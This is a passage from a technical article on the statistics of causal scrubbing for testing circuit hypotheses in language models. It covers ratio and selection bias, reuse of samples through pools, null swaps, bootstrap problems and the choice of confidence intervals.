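Percentage of loss recovered is a ratio, and so is the faithfulness score in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which divides one average difference by another. For estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ of $a$ and $b$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

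$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat a}{\hat b}\right]-\frac{a}{b} \approx \frac{a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat b)}{b^3}-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a,\hat b)}{b^2}$$

In the earlier example, the loss was 0.20 for the intact model, 0.70 for the scrubbed one and 2.20 with shuffled labels. Suppose the researcher knows the intact loss exactly but estimates the shuffled loss with a standard error of 0.1, independently of the scrubbed loss. The same estimate appears in the numerator and the denominator, so $a = -1.5$, $b = -2$, and the denominator's variance and its covariance with the numerator are both 0.01. The bias is −0.06 percentage points, which hardly matters because the error in the shuffled loss makes the score scatter by 1.25 points.

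For a weak behaviour with losses of 2.00, 2.05 and 2.20, the true score is still 75%, but the formula gives a bias of about −6 points. The denominator is only two standard errors from zero, so a single experiment could give almost any percentage. Kouye and Mazo warn that the mean squared error of such a ratio can be infinite. For a classifier, we can avoid estimating the denominator because one pass over the dataset gives the loss for every possible label on every input, and weighting these losses by label frequency gives the exact shuffled loss.

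When a ratio contains a nested average, adding inputs doesn't remove the bias if the number of repetitions per input stays fixed. Kouye and Mazo study Sobol' indices, which measure how much of the variance in a model's output comes from particular inputs. With $M$ repetitions per input, the estimated index converges to the true one multiplied by $MB/(W+MB)$, where $B$ and $W$ are the variances between and within inputs. With $B = 1$, $W = 3$ and four repetitions, an index of 0.50 would come out as 0.29 however many inputs the researcher used. Averaging separate ratios for each input has a similar drawback, because the bias of each ratio depends on the number of runs for that input. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) uses a Taylor expansion to bound this bias in a method for combining benchmark scores. With this bound, the number of inner samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$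 falls from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$.

### Absolute differences

If a researcher reports the absolute difference between the scrubbed and intact losses, noise can only make a true difference of zero look larger. For a roughly normal average of $N$ differences with standard deviation $s$, the expected absolute value is then

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

With $s = 1$ and $N = 1{,}000$ this is about 0.025, so a perfect hypothesis appears to change the loss by 0.025 on average. The bias almost vanishes when the true difference is large compared with the standard error. When the true difference is three standard errors from zero, the bias is less than a thousandth of a standard error. Reporting the signed difference avoids this bias.

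The per-example absolute differences mentioned earlier are harder to handle. Taking the absolute value of the difference in every run and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the average absolute difference, which includes the randomness of the replacements. Estimating the absolute value of each input's average difference instead introduces plug-in bias. If the true differences are zero and the standard deviation within each input is 1, the score would be about 0.80 with one run per input, 0.40 with four and 0.08 with 100, regardless of the number of inputs.

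### Reporting the best of many hypotheses

Researchers often test many hypotheses and report the one with the best score. A hypothesis can score best because it is good or because chance raised its estimate. The maximum is a convex function, so the best estimated score is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Suppose 100 hypotheses are equally good, and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points of loss recovered, as in the first numerical example. The highest score will be about 2.5 standard errors, or 6.3 points, too high on average. With ten hypotheses the excess is 3.8 points, and with 1,000 it is 8.1. Quadrupling the number of runs only halves these figures. The bias is smaller if some hypotheses are clearly better than the rest, or if the program tests them all on the same reference inputs, so that their scores share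 part of the error.

An automated circuit search makes many more comparisons than this, and its choice can depend heavily on the sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures this dependence by repeating the search on resampled data and computing the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scores higher than all of its random sets. This shows that a circuit's score isn't due to its size alone, but it doesn't correct for selection, because nobody chose the random sets for their scores.

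The remedy is to score the winner again with new runs and new reference inputs, and to report only the new score. If the search used 100 runs for each of 100 hypotheses, another 100 runs for the winner add 1% to the computation. The new score is unbiased for the chosen hypothesis, whether or not that hypothesis is the best of the 100. This works only if the researcher accepts the result. Selection bias would return if the researcher responded to a disappointing score by testing the runner-up, and kept going down the list until a score looked good.

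## Reusing samples through dynamic programming

Truncating the recursion leaves part of a hypothesis untested, and multilevel sampling still needs a few full-depth runs, which are infeasible for a hypothesis with 10¹³ paths. Most of the work in such a run is repeated, because the program scrubs a node again whenever another path reaches it, even though all the results come from the same few distributions. Dynamic programming avoids this repetition by solving each subproblem once and reusing the answer. The program could scrub each node a fixed number of times, store the activations in a sample pool, and pick one at random whenever a later node needs it.

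Reusing samples makes the outputs dependent on one another, and for some hypotheses it biases the score. We derived the application to causal scrubbing ourselves, including the proofs and numerical examples, except where we name a source.

### Why one pool can serve every path

In the three-number example, suppose the program is scrubbing node D with the input (8, 0, 4, True). For node A, it draws a random input whose first number exceeds 3. It would do the same if D's input were (5, 6, 7, True), or if some other node also read from A, because the rest of the path doesn't affect the draw once A's answer is fixed as yes.

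To state this generally, let $\mu_{q,v}$ be the distribution of the scrubbed activation for interpretation node $q$ when its value is $v$. Let $F_q$ be the function that the matching network node computes, and $p_1,\dots,p_m$ the interpretation nodes that feed $q$. Then

$$\mu_{q,v} = \text{distribution of } F_q(A_1,\dots,A_m,R), \qquad A_i \sim \mu_{p_i,\,p_i(X)}$$

Here $X$ is a random input on which $q$ has the value $v$, and $p_i(X)$ is the value of $p_i$ on that input. Given $X$, the $A_i$ are independent. $R$ holds the activations of the unimportant parents on another random input. The right-hand side contains only $q$, $v$ and distributions one level closer to the input. If those distributions are the same for every path, then $\mu_{q,v}$ is too. At the bottom level the activations are parts of an input, so the claim holds for every node by induction.

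### The algorithm and its cost

The program works from the inputs towards the output, so the pools it needs always exist already:

```
for each node q between the inputs and the output:
    for each value v of q:
        repeat K times:
            ref = random input on which q has the value v
            add sample(q, ref) to pool[q, v]

sample(q, ref):
    other = random input from the dataset
    for each parent p of q's match in the network:
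        if p is an important input: value[p] = p's part of ref
        else if p matches an interpretation node r that feeds q:
            value[p] = random item from pool[r, value of r on ref]
        else:
            value[p] = activation of p on other
    return the result of applying F_q to value

estimate = mean of sample(output, x) over N random inputs x
```

In the three-number example, A, B and D each have a yes-or-no value, so there are six pools. To add an item to D's yes pool, the program might draw the input (8, 0, 4, True), which gives yes at A and no at B. It then takes one item from A's yes pool and one from B's no pool, computes C on a random input, and applies D's function to the three activations. The yes at A and the no at B come from the same real input, which preserves the correlations that the hypothesis specifies.

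Building the pools takes $K$ node evaluations for each combination of node and value, however many paths there are. With $K = 1{,}000$ and two possible values per head, the network with 144 attention heads from the section on path counting needs 288,000 head evaluations. At a million evaluations per second, these take about 0.3 seconds, excluding the time to add stored activations together, while one run of the recursion would take nine months.

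Memory can become the limit instead. If an activation is a vector of 768 four-byte numbers, these pools take up 0.9 gigabytes for a single position in the text, and proportionally more for a whole sequence.

Pools also help with a more aggressive form of scrubbing. Geiger and colleagues' algorithm for causal scrubbing gives a separate random input to every unimportant connection and to every connection upstream of it. This changes the estimand, as the sharing rule for unimportant parents does. It also makes the recursion follow every path in the network, even for a tiny hypothesis. With pools, each unimportant node needs only one pool, because all inputs are equivalent there.

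### Few values and many values

Rainforth and colleagues' theorem about an outer variable with few values, described in the previous section, is similar but covers only one level of nesting. Their estimator keeps the ordinary Monte Carlo rate by computing a separate inner average for each of the variable's $C$ possible values. They stress that the inner samples must be independent of the outer draws, which is possible because the program can fix each value in advance as a constant.

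Sample pools apply this idea at every level, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they pass on individual samples rather than averages, and because different items in one pool can contain the same item from a lower pool. For a fixed hypothesis with a bounded loss, we use a separate argument, which treats correlation and then bias, to show that the mean squared error is of order $1/K$ when $N$ is at least proportional to $K$.

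The theorem treats $C$ as fixed, so the rate doesn't show how computation and storage grow with the number of values. Suppose each of the 144 heads encodes a continuous feature that is different on each of 100,000 inputs. With $K = 100$, the pools contain 1.44 billion activations. Computing them would take about 24 minutes at the same speed, but storing them would take 4.4 terabytes. Most would also go unused, since a run rarely needs any particular value. Redwood Research gives a natural example where values hardly ever repeat, since there is probably only one sequence in web text with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain last name at positions 13, 46 and 234.

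Rounding the feature reduces the number of pools, but it also permits swaps that the original hypothesis forbids, so the score is for a coarser hypothesis. Another option is to reuse samples across values and correct for the difference with weights. *Sample Recycling Method* (Feng and Li, 2021) does this for nested simulations in finance. It simulates future prices from one reference scenario, then reuses the simulations for another scenario, weighting each by the ratio of its probability density under the new scenario to its density under the reference scenario.

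This can't work between different values of a node in ordinary causal scrubbing. The value of an interpretation node is a function of its parents' values, so each combination of parent values gives only one value of the node, and every weight would be zero. It could work in the generalised version that Redwood Research has experimented with, where a hypothesis specifies a probability for each swap and can allow swaps between inputs whose features are only approximately equal.

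Even then, the weights are useful only over short distances. Suppose swaps follow a normal distribution around the feature's value with standard deviation $h$, and the dataset covers the feature evenly. For a value at distance $\delta$ from the reference, the average squared weight is $e^{\delta^2/h^2}$. Dividing the pool size by this number gives the usual estimate of how many unweighted samples the pool is equivalent to. A pool of 100 is equivalent to about 37 unweighted samples at a distance of $h$, and about 2 at $2h$.

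### When the interpretation graph is a tree

Suppose every interpretation node between the inputs and the output feeds only one other node. Each output then uses one item from each node's pools, and the items that meet at a node come from separate branches.

Pooling leaves the distribution of each output unchanged in this case. Assume that every item in the pools feeding $q$ has the right distribution. The program's choice of item doesn't depend on the item's contents, so the chosen item has the right distribution too. Pools on different branches share no draws, so the chosen items are independent given the parents' values. The new item is therefore a sample from $\mu_{q,v}$. By induction, the output also has the right distribution, so the mean loss is unbiased for any $K$, even $K = 1$.

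Two outputs can still contain the same item, which makes them correlated. So the variance of the mean is no longer the variance of one output divided by $N$.

Pooling is also least necessary on trees, because a recursive run visits each node only once. It saves computation on a tree only when the program produces many more outputs than a node's pools have items. The large savings come from graphs in which paths separate and meet again, which are also the graphs where the estimates are biased.

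### When paths meet again

In a new example, suppose nodes B and C both read from A, and D reads from both of them. The recursion scrubs A twice, on separate inputs. With pools, the program picks an item from A's pool for B and then picks again for C. If both need the same value of A, the two picks are the same item with probability $1/K$.

For the simplest calculation, let D multiply the two activations, and let each be a draw with mean 1 and variance 1. The expected product of independent draws is 1. If both draws are the same item, the expected product is the mean square, which is $1 + 1 = 2$. So the pooled expectation is

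$$\left(1-\frac1K\right)\cdot 1 + \frac1K\cdot 2 = 1+\frac1K$$

This is 1.01 for $K = 100$ and 1.2 for $K = 5$. Drawing more outputs makes no difference to it.

The bias can have either sign. In the earlier example of a node that adds two parents' errors, the loss is 2 when the errors are independent. If both parents copy their error from one pool, the expected loss is $2 + 2/K$. If one parent also reverses the sign of the error it copies, the expected loss is $2 - 2/K$.

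Rainforth and colleagues avoid the same problem when a quantity depends on a product of $L$ averages over variables that may be correlated. They draw $L$ complete samples, then take the first variable from the first sample, the second from the second, and so on. The treeified graph also keeps the draws independent by giving each path its own input.

To bound the bias in general, trace one output back through the pools. Every item in its history contains fresh random draws of its own, so the output has the right distribution unless the same item turns up twice. If the recursion would visit node $q$ a total of $n_q$ times, there are $n_q(n_q-1)/2$ pairs of visits, and each pair shares an item with probability at most $1/K$. For a loss that varies over a range of at most $H$, therefore,

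$$|\text{bias}| \le \frac{H}{K}\sum_q \frac{n_q(n_q-1)}{2}$$

For accuracy, where $H = 1$, a single node with ten visits needs a pool of 4,500 to guarantee a bias of at most 0.01. The bound is useless for the 144-head network because a head in the first layer has about 1.8 × 10¹² paths to the output.

The actual bias may still be small. Suppose a node averages $n$ items from one pool, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and applies a smooth function $g$. Repeated items add $\sigma^2(1-1/n)/K$ to the variance of the average, which changes the expected result by about $g''\sigma^2(1-1/n)/(2K)$. This change never exceeds $g''\sigma^2/(2K)$ in size, however large $n$ is, and has the same form as the plug-in bias, with the pool size in place of the number of inner samples. But if the node adds the items without dividing by $n$, the excess variance grows roughly as $n^2$. So we cannot determine how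 large $K$ has to be for a deep network just from knowing that the bias is of order $1/K$.

Repeating the calculation with pools twice as large provides a practical check on the bias. If the bias is $c/K$, the first estimate exceeds the second by $c/(2K)$ on average, which is the bias that remains in the second. Subtracting this difference from the second estimate removes the leading term of the bias. In the product example, the two expectations are 1.01 and 1.005, and the corrected expectation is 1. Deeper graphs can have terms of order $1/K^2$ or higher, so a third pool size helps check whether the estimates change in proportion to $1/K$.

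The program could also forbid B and C from using the same item. This removes the bias if A's items are independent. In a deeper graph, two different items at A may both contain the same item from a lower pool, so the program would have to record each item's history. Using separate pools for every path would avoid this, but the number of samples would again grow exponentially.

### The variance floor

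Once the pools exist, each extra output takes only one evaluation of the final node. But the outputs all reuse the same items, so their mean converges to an average over the pools' contents, and this average has its own random error.

A second product example uses two separate pools of 100 items each, all with mean 1 and variance 1. No item is paired with itself, so there is no bias, and the program can form all 10,000 pairs. A single product has a variance of $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$. Treating the pairs as independent gives a naive standard error of $\sqrt{3/10{,}000}$, or 0.017, but the true standard deviation of the average is 0.142.

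The theory of U-statistics, which Wassily Hoeffding developed for averages over combinations of sampled items, explains the difference. Write the error of one product as

$$XY - 1 = (X-1) + (Y-1) + (X-1)(Y-1)$$

Each of the three terms has a variance of 1. Averaging over all 10,000 pairs reduces the variance of the last term to 1/10,000. But the first term depends only on $X$, and there are only 100 values of $X$, so its variance falls only to 1/100. The same is true of the second term. The total variance is 0.0201, which gives a standard deviation of 0.142. Using each item once, in 100 separate pairs, would give a standard deviation of 0.173, so the other 9,900 pairs reduce the error by less than a fifth.

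A V-statistic is the corresponding average when an item can be combined with itself. If both factors come from one pool of 100, the average over all pairs is the square of the pool's mean. This square has an expectation of 1.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.2.

In practice the program picks items at random for each output. With the two separate pools, the mean of $N$ outputs has the following errors:

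| Outputs | Naive standard error | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.223 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.152 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.143 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.142 |

For a tree-shaped hypothesis, we get the general approximation

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{N} + \frac1K\sum_{q,v}\pi_{q,v}^2\,\zeta_{q,v}$$

where $\pi_{q,v}$ is the share of outputs that use value $v$ at node $q$, and $\zeta_{q,v}$ is the variance in expected loss from one item in that pool to another. The second term is the variance floor. In the example it is 2/100, and 150 outputs are enough to bring the first term down to the same size.

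The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of items among the pools. Each pool's size should be proportional to $\pi_{q,v}\sqrt{\zeta_{q,v}}$, so if the items for two values vary equally in effect, the rarer value needs a smaller pool.

To get a trustworthy standard error, the researcher can rebuild all the pools several times, from the inputs up. Each rebuild gives one independent estimate. With 20 rebuilds of the two pools, the overall mean has a standard deviation of 0.142/√20, or 0.032. The researcher can estimate this from the spread of the 20 results, though that estimate will typically be off by about 16%. Rebuilding only the top layer isn't enough, because the results would still share the errors of the lower pools.

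Rebuilding the pools doesn't reduce the bias from reconverging paths, because every rebuild has the same bias. Suppose the budget allows 2,000 items for the single-pool product. With 20 rebuilds of 100 items, squared bias contributes about 0.0001 to the mean squared error and variance contributes about 0.002. With 200 rebuilds of 10 items, the variance is about the same but the squared bias is 0.01. It's therefore better to make the pools large and rebuild them only as many times as the standard error requires.

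### Sharing a single draw

With $K = 1$, each pool contains one item, so every path that uses a given node and value receives the same activation. The program has to rebuild the pools for every output, but each output still requires at most one evaluation per node and value. In the product example, both factors are now the same draw, so the expected product is 2.

Reusing samples from a small pool gives a precise estimate of a different quantity from the treeified estimand. When all paths need the same value of A, there is only one activation of A, as in the ordinary network, and the test no longer treeifies that node. Some treeification remains if B and C need different values of A. A test on the fully untreeified network would also have to take all interpretation values from a single reference input. Increasing the pool size $K$ gradually moves the estimand towards the treeified one, so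 a result from small pools is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports $K$.

### Whether to treeify

Treeifying gives B and C separate activations of A because, under a typical hypothesis, only A's yes-or-no answer matters. If so, B and C should each work with any activation of A that represents the right answer, regardless of which one the other receives. Giving both the same activation would not test this. For example, B might pass on an error in A's activation and C might subtract it. The network would then perform well with a shared activation and badly with separate ones, which would show that the hypothesis had left out a mechanism.

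In the comments on Redwood Research's causal scrubbing post, one co-author later considered whether a simpler algorithm would have been enough. He guessed not, because he saw no way to get a single number for a whole explanation without applying every intervention at once. This supports making all the replacements together, but it doesn't settle whether paths should share them, because a test with $K = 1$ also makes them all in one pass.

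Separate draws, however, may create combinations of activations that never occur on real data. If performance then falls, the cause may be the unfamiliar combination rather than an error in the explanation. Another commenter on Redwood's post worried that causal scrubbing is too strict about what counts as a circuit.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treeify the network but argue for feeding one shared input to all the unimportant paths. One reason, as with Redwood's sharing rule, is that splitting an unimportant node into several parts shouldn't change the result. Sharing also lets paths cancel. Suppose one path carries $x$ to the output and a second carries approximately $-x$. Each matters on its own, but together they have almost no effect, which a test with separate inputs would miss. Sharing also reduces computation, because their software can compute a repeated expression once and store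 it.

These arguments are about unimportant paths, and we think they are weaker for important ones. If a hypothesis treats a group of paths as irrelevant, its claim is about the group, so it is reasonable to replace the group as a whole. Assigning a meaning to A's activation, however, is a claim about every node that receives it. A researcher who believes that B and C must receive the same activation can express this under Redwood's rules by combining nodes into one.

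Many circuit studies use simpler tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes causal scrubbing, which allows any number of alternative inputs, as the most comprehensive of Redwood's methods. It treats the now standard test of whether a path matters at all as a narrower version, and tests of single connections between attention heads as a further simplification. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, one other input supplies every activation outside the circuit. These choices keep the computation manageable, but they are not evidence that independent draws are wrong.

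Pools make it practical to report both the score for $K = 1$ and the limit for large $K$. The difference between them measures how much later nodes depend on having the same activation, beyond the value that the hypothesis assigns to it. In the product example, the difference is 1, which is the variance of the activation within its equivalence class. A small difference would make the dispute irrelevant for that hypothesis, unless effects in opposite directions cancel. A large difference would indicate which nodes to check for shared information.

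### Similar algorithms in other fields

Financial mathematicians met the same exponential growth when pricing options that the holder can exercise on any of several dates. On each date, the holder compares the immediate payoff with the expected payoff from waiting, which depends on the same comparison on the next date. Mark Broadie and Paul Glasserman's random tree method simulates $b$ possible next prices for each price it reaches. With $b = 50$, five steps produce 312.5 million endpoints. The method gives one estimate that is too high on average and another that is too low, and both converge to the true price as $b$ grows.

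The stochastic mesh method keeps only $b$ prices per date and treats all of them as possible successors of every price on the date before. With 50 prices per date, there are 2,500 connections between consecutive dates. Prices are continuous, so the dynamic program needs weights like those Feng and Li use. *Application of Stochastic Mesh Method to Efficient Approximation of CVA* (2015) estimates the cost of the risk that a trading partner defaults. It calculates each weight by dividing the probability density of moving from one price to another by the average density of reaching that second price from all the simulated ones. It uses the same simulated paths to build the mesh and to calculate the final average, much as pooled scrubbing reuses its items.

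Regression methods replace the nested simulation with a fitted formula for the expected payoff from waiting. *Faster Comparison of Stopping Times by Nested Conditional Monte Carlo* (2014) contrasts regression with the mesh and notes that simulating more paths can make the mesh's bias as small as desired. With regression, some error remains if the chosen formula can't fit the true relationship. Regression also suits causal scrubbing poorly because it predicts an average, while a node in a scrubbed network needs a complete sampled activation.

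The guarantees for meshes depend on overlap between the distributions. *Weighted mesh algorithms for general Markov decision processes* (2024) proves an error bound for random processes that a decision-maker can influence. One version of the bound assumes a bounded state space, bounded rewards, and transition densities that vary smoothly and never fall below a positive constant. Every state must therefore be reachable from every other in one step. Exact equivalence classes violate this condition, for the same reason that density weights fail between two values of a node. Separate pools avoid the need for overlap, but only work if there are a manageable number of values.

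Population dynamics algorithms are the closest match to sample pools. Physicists developed them to study disordered materials, and probabilists use them for recursive distributional equations, in which a random quantity has the same distribution as some function of independent copies of itself. The algorithm keeps a large population of samples, applies the function to members picked at random, and stores the results as the next generation. This is the pool algorithm with the same function at every level. Under conditions on the equation, Mariana Olvera-Cravioto has proved that the population's distribution converges to the right one as the population grows and that averages over it are consistent. Her results don't apply directly to causal scrubbing, where every node has its own function, and they don't determine how large a pool a given network needs.

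The time an exact calculation takes depends on the shape of a graph. Dechter, Raichev and colleagues, in *Graph-based Complexity for Causal Effect by Empirical Plug-in*, study formulas that express the effect of an intervention as sums and products of probabilities estimated from data. Evaluating a formula over $n$ variables with $k$ values each takes time of order $nk^{w+1}$, where the treewidth $w$ is small for graphs that resemble trees and large for densely connected ones. If each variable has ten values, this is $100n$ for a treewidth of 1 and $1{,}000{,}000n$ for a treewidth of 5.

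Dechter and colleagues show that the cost is often far lower, because most combinations of values never occur in the data. Let $t$ be the largest number of combinations with nonzero probability in any one table. Their alternative bound is $t$ raised to the hypertree width, a measure related to treewidth. In one example, the treewidth bound is of order $k^{98}$, but the hypertree bound is proportional to $t$.

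By this standard, treeifying makes dynamic programming easier. Filling a pool requires only the joint distribution of the values of one node's parents, which the dataset gives directly. An exact calculation on the untreeified network would also have to track every activation that two later nodes share, and the number of these depends on the graph's width. But the bounds of Dechter and colleagues are for finite tables. Scrubbed activations are vectors with no short list of possible values, so even after treeifying, a pool can only approximate their distribution.

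## Finite datasets, confidence intervals and stopping rules

Full runs, truncated runs and sample pools all draw their replacements from one dataset, so they estimate the scrubbed expectation on that dataset. Researchers usually care about a wider population, such as all the text on the web, and the dataset is a small sample of it. Another sample would have given a different scrubbed expectation, and we can't learn how different by doing more runs on the first sample. The derivations and numerical examples in this section are our own unless we name a source.

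### Monte Carlo error and dataset error

Let $D$ be a dataset of $n$ inputs drawn independently from a population. Let $S(D)$ be the scrubbed expectation on $D$, and $S$ the value that scrubbing would have if every draw came from the whole population. The error of a mean over $N$ runs has two parts:

$$\bar Y - S = \underbrace{\big(\bar Y - S(D)\big)}_{\text{Monte Carlo error}} + \underbrace{\big(S(D) - S\big)}_{\text{dataset error}}$$

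If the runs are independent given the dataset, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid D)]}{N} + \mathrm{Var}\big(S(D)\big)$$

Only the first term depends on $N$. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 and $S(D)$ varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 0.03. With 100 runs, the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 0.098, and it contains $S$ about 91% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 0.0098 and contains $S$ only 25% of the time. It still contains $S(D)$ 95% of the time, but runs on one dataset can't guarantee the same coverage for $S$.

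*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures dataset error for circuits by resampling a test set of 200 prompts twice and scoring the same circuit on both resamples. It uses the gap between the scores to set a noise floor. If a circuit's score drops by less than this floor on a new set of prompts, the circuit may be no worse.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, report the two errors separately. They look for attention heads that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt. They repeat each random intervention 12 times and report the spread as Monte Carlo error, and they resample prompts to estimate the error due to the choice of prompts. Three of their four symbol orderings allow only one prompt for each count, so all 96 rows in an evaluation batch are copies of the same prompt. They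 report no interval over prompts for those orderings, since repeating a prompt gives no information about other prompts.

### Null swaps

The published sampler chooses at random among all the inputs that agree with the reference at a node, including the reference itself. Drawing the reference produces a null swap. An input that is alone in its equivalence class gets a null swap every time, so the test never replaces it. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't test a hypothesis on inputs without a match.

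The expected share of null swaps is easy to calculate. Suppose a node divides the $n$ inputs into $C$ occupied classes, and class $c$ has $n_c$ members. The reference falls in class $c$ with probability $n_c/n$, and the program then draws the same input again with probability $1/n_c$. Therefore

$$P(\text{null swap}) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{n_c}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n_c} = \frac{C}{n}$$

With 2,500 classes among 10,000 inputs, 25% of the swaps at that node are null. The formula holds at every depth because each input the recursion draws follows the dataset distribution. All inputs are equivalent for an unimportant node, so only $1/n$ of its swaps are null.

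Class sizes cancel out of the formula, but they affect which inputs get the null swaps. If all 2,500 classes have four members, every input has a one in four chance of a null swap at each draw. If 2,499 inputs are each alone in a class and the other 7,501 form one class, almost all the null swaps happen to the same quarter of the dataset. For a hypothesis with a chain of three nodes, about 1.6% of runs have null swaps at all three if the classes of four at different nodes are unrelated, compared with 25% if the same 2,499 inputs are alone at every node.

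### Why null swaps tend to flatter specific hypotheses

Consider a hypothesis that replaces a single activation. For inputs in class $c$, let $u_c$ be the average loss in the population when the activation stays as it is, and $m_c$ the average loss when it comes from an independent member of the class. On the dataset, the expected loss for a reference in class $c$ is $(1-1/n_c)\,m_c + u_c/n_c$. Averaging over the dataset gives

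$$\mathbb{E}[S(D)] - S = -\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{occupied } c}(m_c-u_c)\Big]$$

Each occupied class contributes once, regardless of its size. If a real swap has the same effect in every class, the bias is the negative of that effect multiplied by the share of null swaps.

In the running example, the intact loss is 0.20 and the loss with shuffled labels is 2.20. If real swaps raise the loss to 0.80, the hypothesis should score 70%. But if 25% of the swaps are null, the scrubbed loss is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, and the score is 77.5%.

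Dividing a hypothesis's classes more finely makes it more specific and can only increase $C$. The share of null swaps then rises, and the score moves towards 100% even if the network doesn't use the finer distinctions. Adding nodes can also make a hypothesis more specific, but it adds replacements, so the score may still fall, as it did for Redwood's parenthesis checker.

The bias can also go the other way. If swaps lower the loss, for example by averaging out harmful noise, then $m_c$ is below $u_c$ and null swaps raise the scrubbed loss. They still pull the loss towards the intact value, but this may not hold for a hypothesis with several nodes. Suppose real swaps at one node raise the loss by 0.3, real swaps at another lower it by 0.3, and the effects add. The true change is zero. If 40% of the swaps at the first node are null and none at the second, the measured change is 0.18 − 0.30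 = −0.12, so a hypothesis that preserves the average loss appears to lower it.

### Excluding the original and generating matches

The simplest remedy is to draw only from the other members of the class. For the single replacement above, this removes the bias in every class with at least two members. It also changes the estimand on the dataset, $S(D)$, usually to a value closer to $S$. The published definition includes null swaps, and the mean over runs was already unbiased for that definition.

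Excluding the original doesn't help inputs that have no match. Suppose the 2,500 classes consist of 2,000 single inputs and 500 classes of 16. Excluding the original lowers the share of null swaps only from 25% to 20%. Also dropping the 2,000 unmatched inputs would eliminate null swaps, but the score would then be an average over only the 80% of inputs with common values, and a network may treat rare inputs differently.

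With recursion, the program can return to an input after leaving it. If two successive nodes have the same classes of four inputs and each draw excludes only the input one level up, the second draw returns the original reference a third of the time. Excluding every input already used in the run would prevent this, but in a deep hypothesis the small classes would soon run out of inputs. Exclusion also makes each draw depend on the previous input itself, not only on its value at the node, so the maximum-entropy theorem no longer describes the result exactly.

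Redwood Research suggests generating matching inputs instead of searching the dataset for them. This is easy for artificial tasks. For example, if each prompt comes from a template with slots for names, a program can keep the slots that must match and refill the others as often as needed. For ordinary text, a language model could write the matches, but they would follow that model's distribution. If its text differs from the dataset in a way that matters to the network being studied, the loss may rise even though the hypothesis is right. Generating the reference inputs the same way would remove this mismatch, but the result would then be about generated text.

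We suggest reporting $C/n$ for every important node, whichever rule a researcher uses. It requires only the interpretation graph's values on the dataset, so the researcher can compute it before the first run.

### What goes wrong with the bootstrap

The bootstrap is the standard way to estimate dataset error. It draws $n$ inputs from the dataset with replacement, recomputes the score on this resample, and repeats this many times. Some inputs appear more than once in a resample, and swapping an input for its own copy has no effect.

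To find the share of null swaps in a resample, let $w_i$ be the number of copies of input $i$, and $W_c$ the number of rows from class $c$. A row holding input $i$ draws a copy of itself with probability $w_i/W_c$. Averaging over resamples gives an expected share of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[1 + p_c\Big(1-\frac{1}{n_c}\Big)\Big], \qquad p_c = 1-\Big(1-\frac{n_c}{n}\Big)^n \approx 1-e^{-n_c}$$

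where $p_c$ is the chance that the class appears in the resample at all. Classes with one member contribute as much as before, and large classes contribute almost twice as much. With 2,500 classes of four, the share rises from 25% to 43%.

In the running example, the scrubbed loss then averages about 0.54 over resamples (a score of 83%), compared with 0.65 on the dataset (77.5%) and 0.80 in the population (70%). An interval made from the middle 95% of the bootstrap scores would be centred near 83%, further from the true score of 70% than the original estimate of 77.5%.

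Excluding copies along with the original fixes most of this, but some inputs still lose all their matches because the resample omits those matches by chance. This affects about $e^{-(n_c-1)}$ of the rows from a class of size $n_c$, which is 5% for classes of four and 37% for pairs.

Subsampling without replacement avoids copies, but it leaves fewer members in each class. A random half of the dataset still contains at least one member of 94% of the classes of four, so the share of null swaps is 47%, higher than with the bootstrap. A 90% subsample raises the share less, to 28%. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses random subsampling for a different purpose, to make circuit discovery less dependent on the dataset.

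Another option is to resample only the reference inputs and keep the full dataset as the source of replacements. The expected share of null swaps then stays at $C/n$. Li and colleagues similarly bootstrap pairs of prompts while keeping the bank of replacement activations fixed, so their intervals are conditional on the bank. An interval computed this way for causal scrubbing would also omit the part of the dataset error that comes from the replacements.

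When data are plentiful, a researcher can avoid resampling by scrubbing on, say, ten separate datasets of 10,000 inputs each. The spread of the ten scores reflects both kinds of error. It doesn't reveal the bias from null swaps, which affects all ten scores alike, but comparing the scores with those from datasets of 20,000 inputs would.

### Choosing an interval

The right confidence interval for the Monte Carlo error depends on how the runs are related and how the researcher uses the losses from those runs.

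| Score | Interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of independent runs | Mean ± 1.96 standard errors | Finite variance, and enough runs for a roughly normal mean |
| Mean of independent bounded runs | Hoeffding | Known bounds on the score |
| Accuracy | Exact binomial | Independent runs, each right or wrong |
| Mean of runs that share pools | $t$ interval across complete rebuilds | Independent rebuilds with roughly normal means, and negligible pool bias |
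| Ratio with a large denominator | Delta method | A denominator many standard errors from zero |
| Ratio with a small denominator | Fieller | Jointly normal numerator and denominator, with known variances and covariance |

The normal interval is the narrowest of the first three, but rare large losses can make it misleading. If one run in 1,000 has a loss of 50, those runs add 0.05 to the true mean. An experiment with 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and then neither the sample mean nor its standard error reflects these losses.

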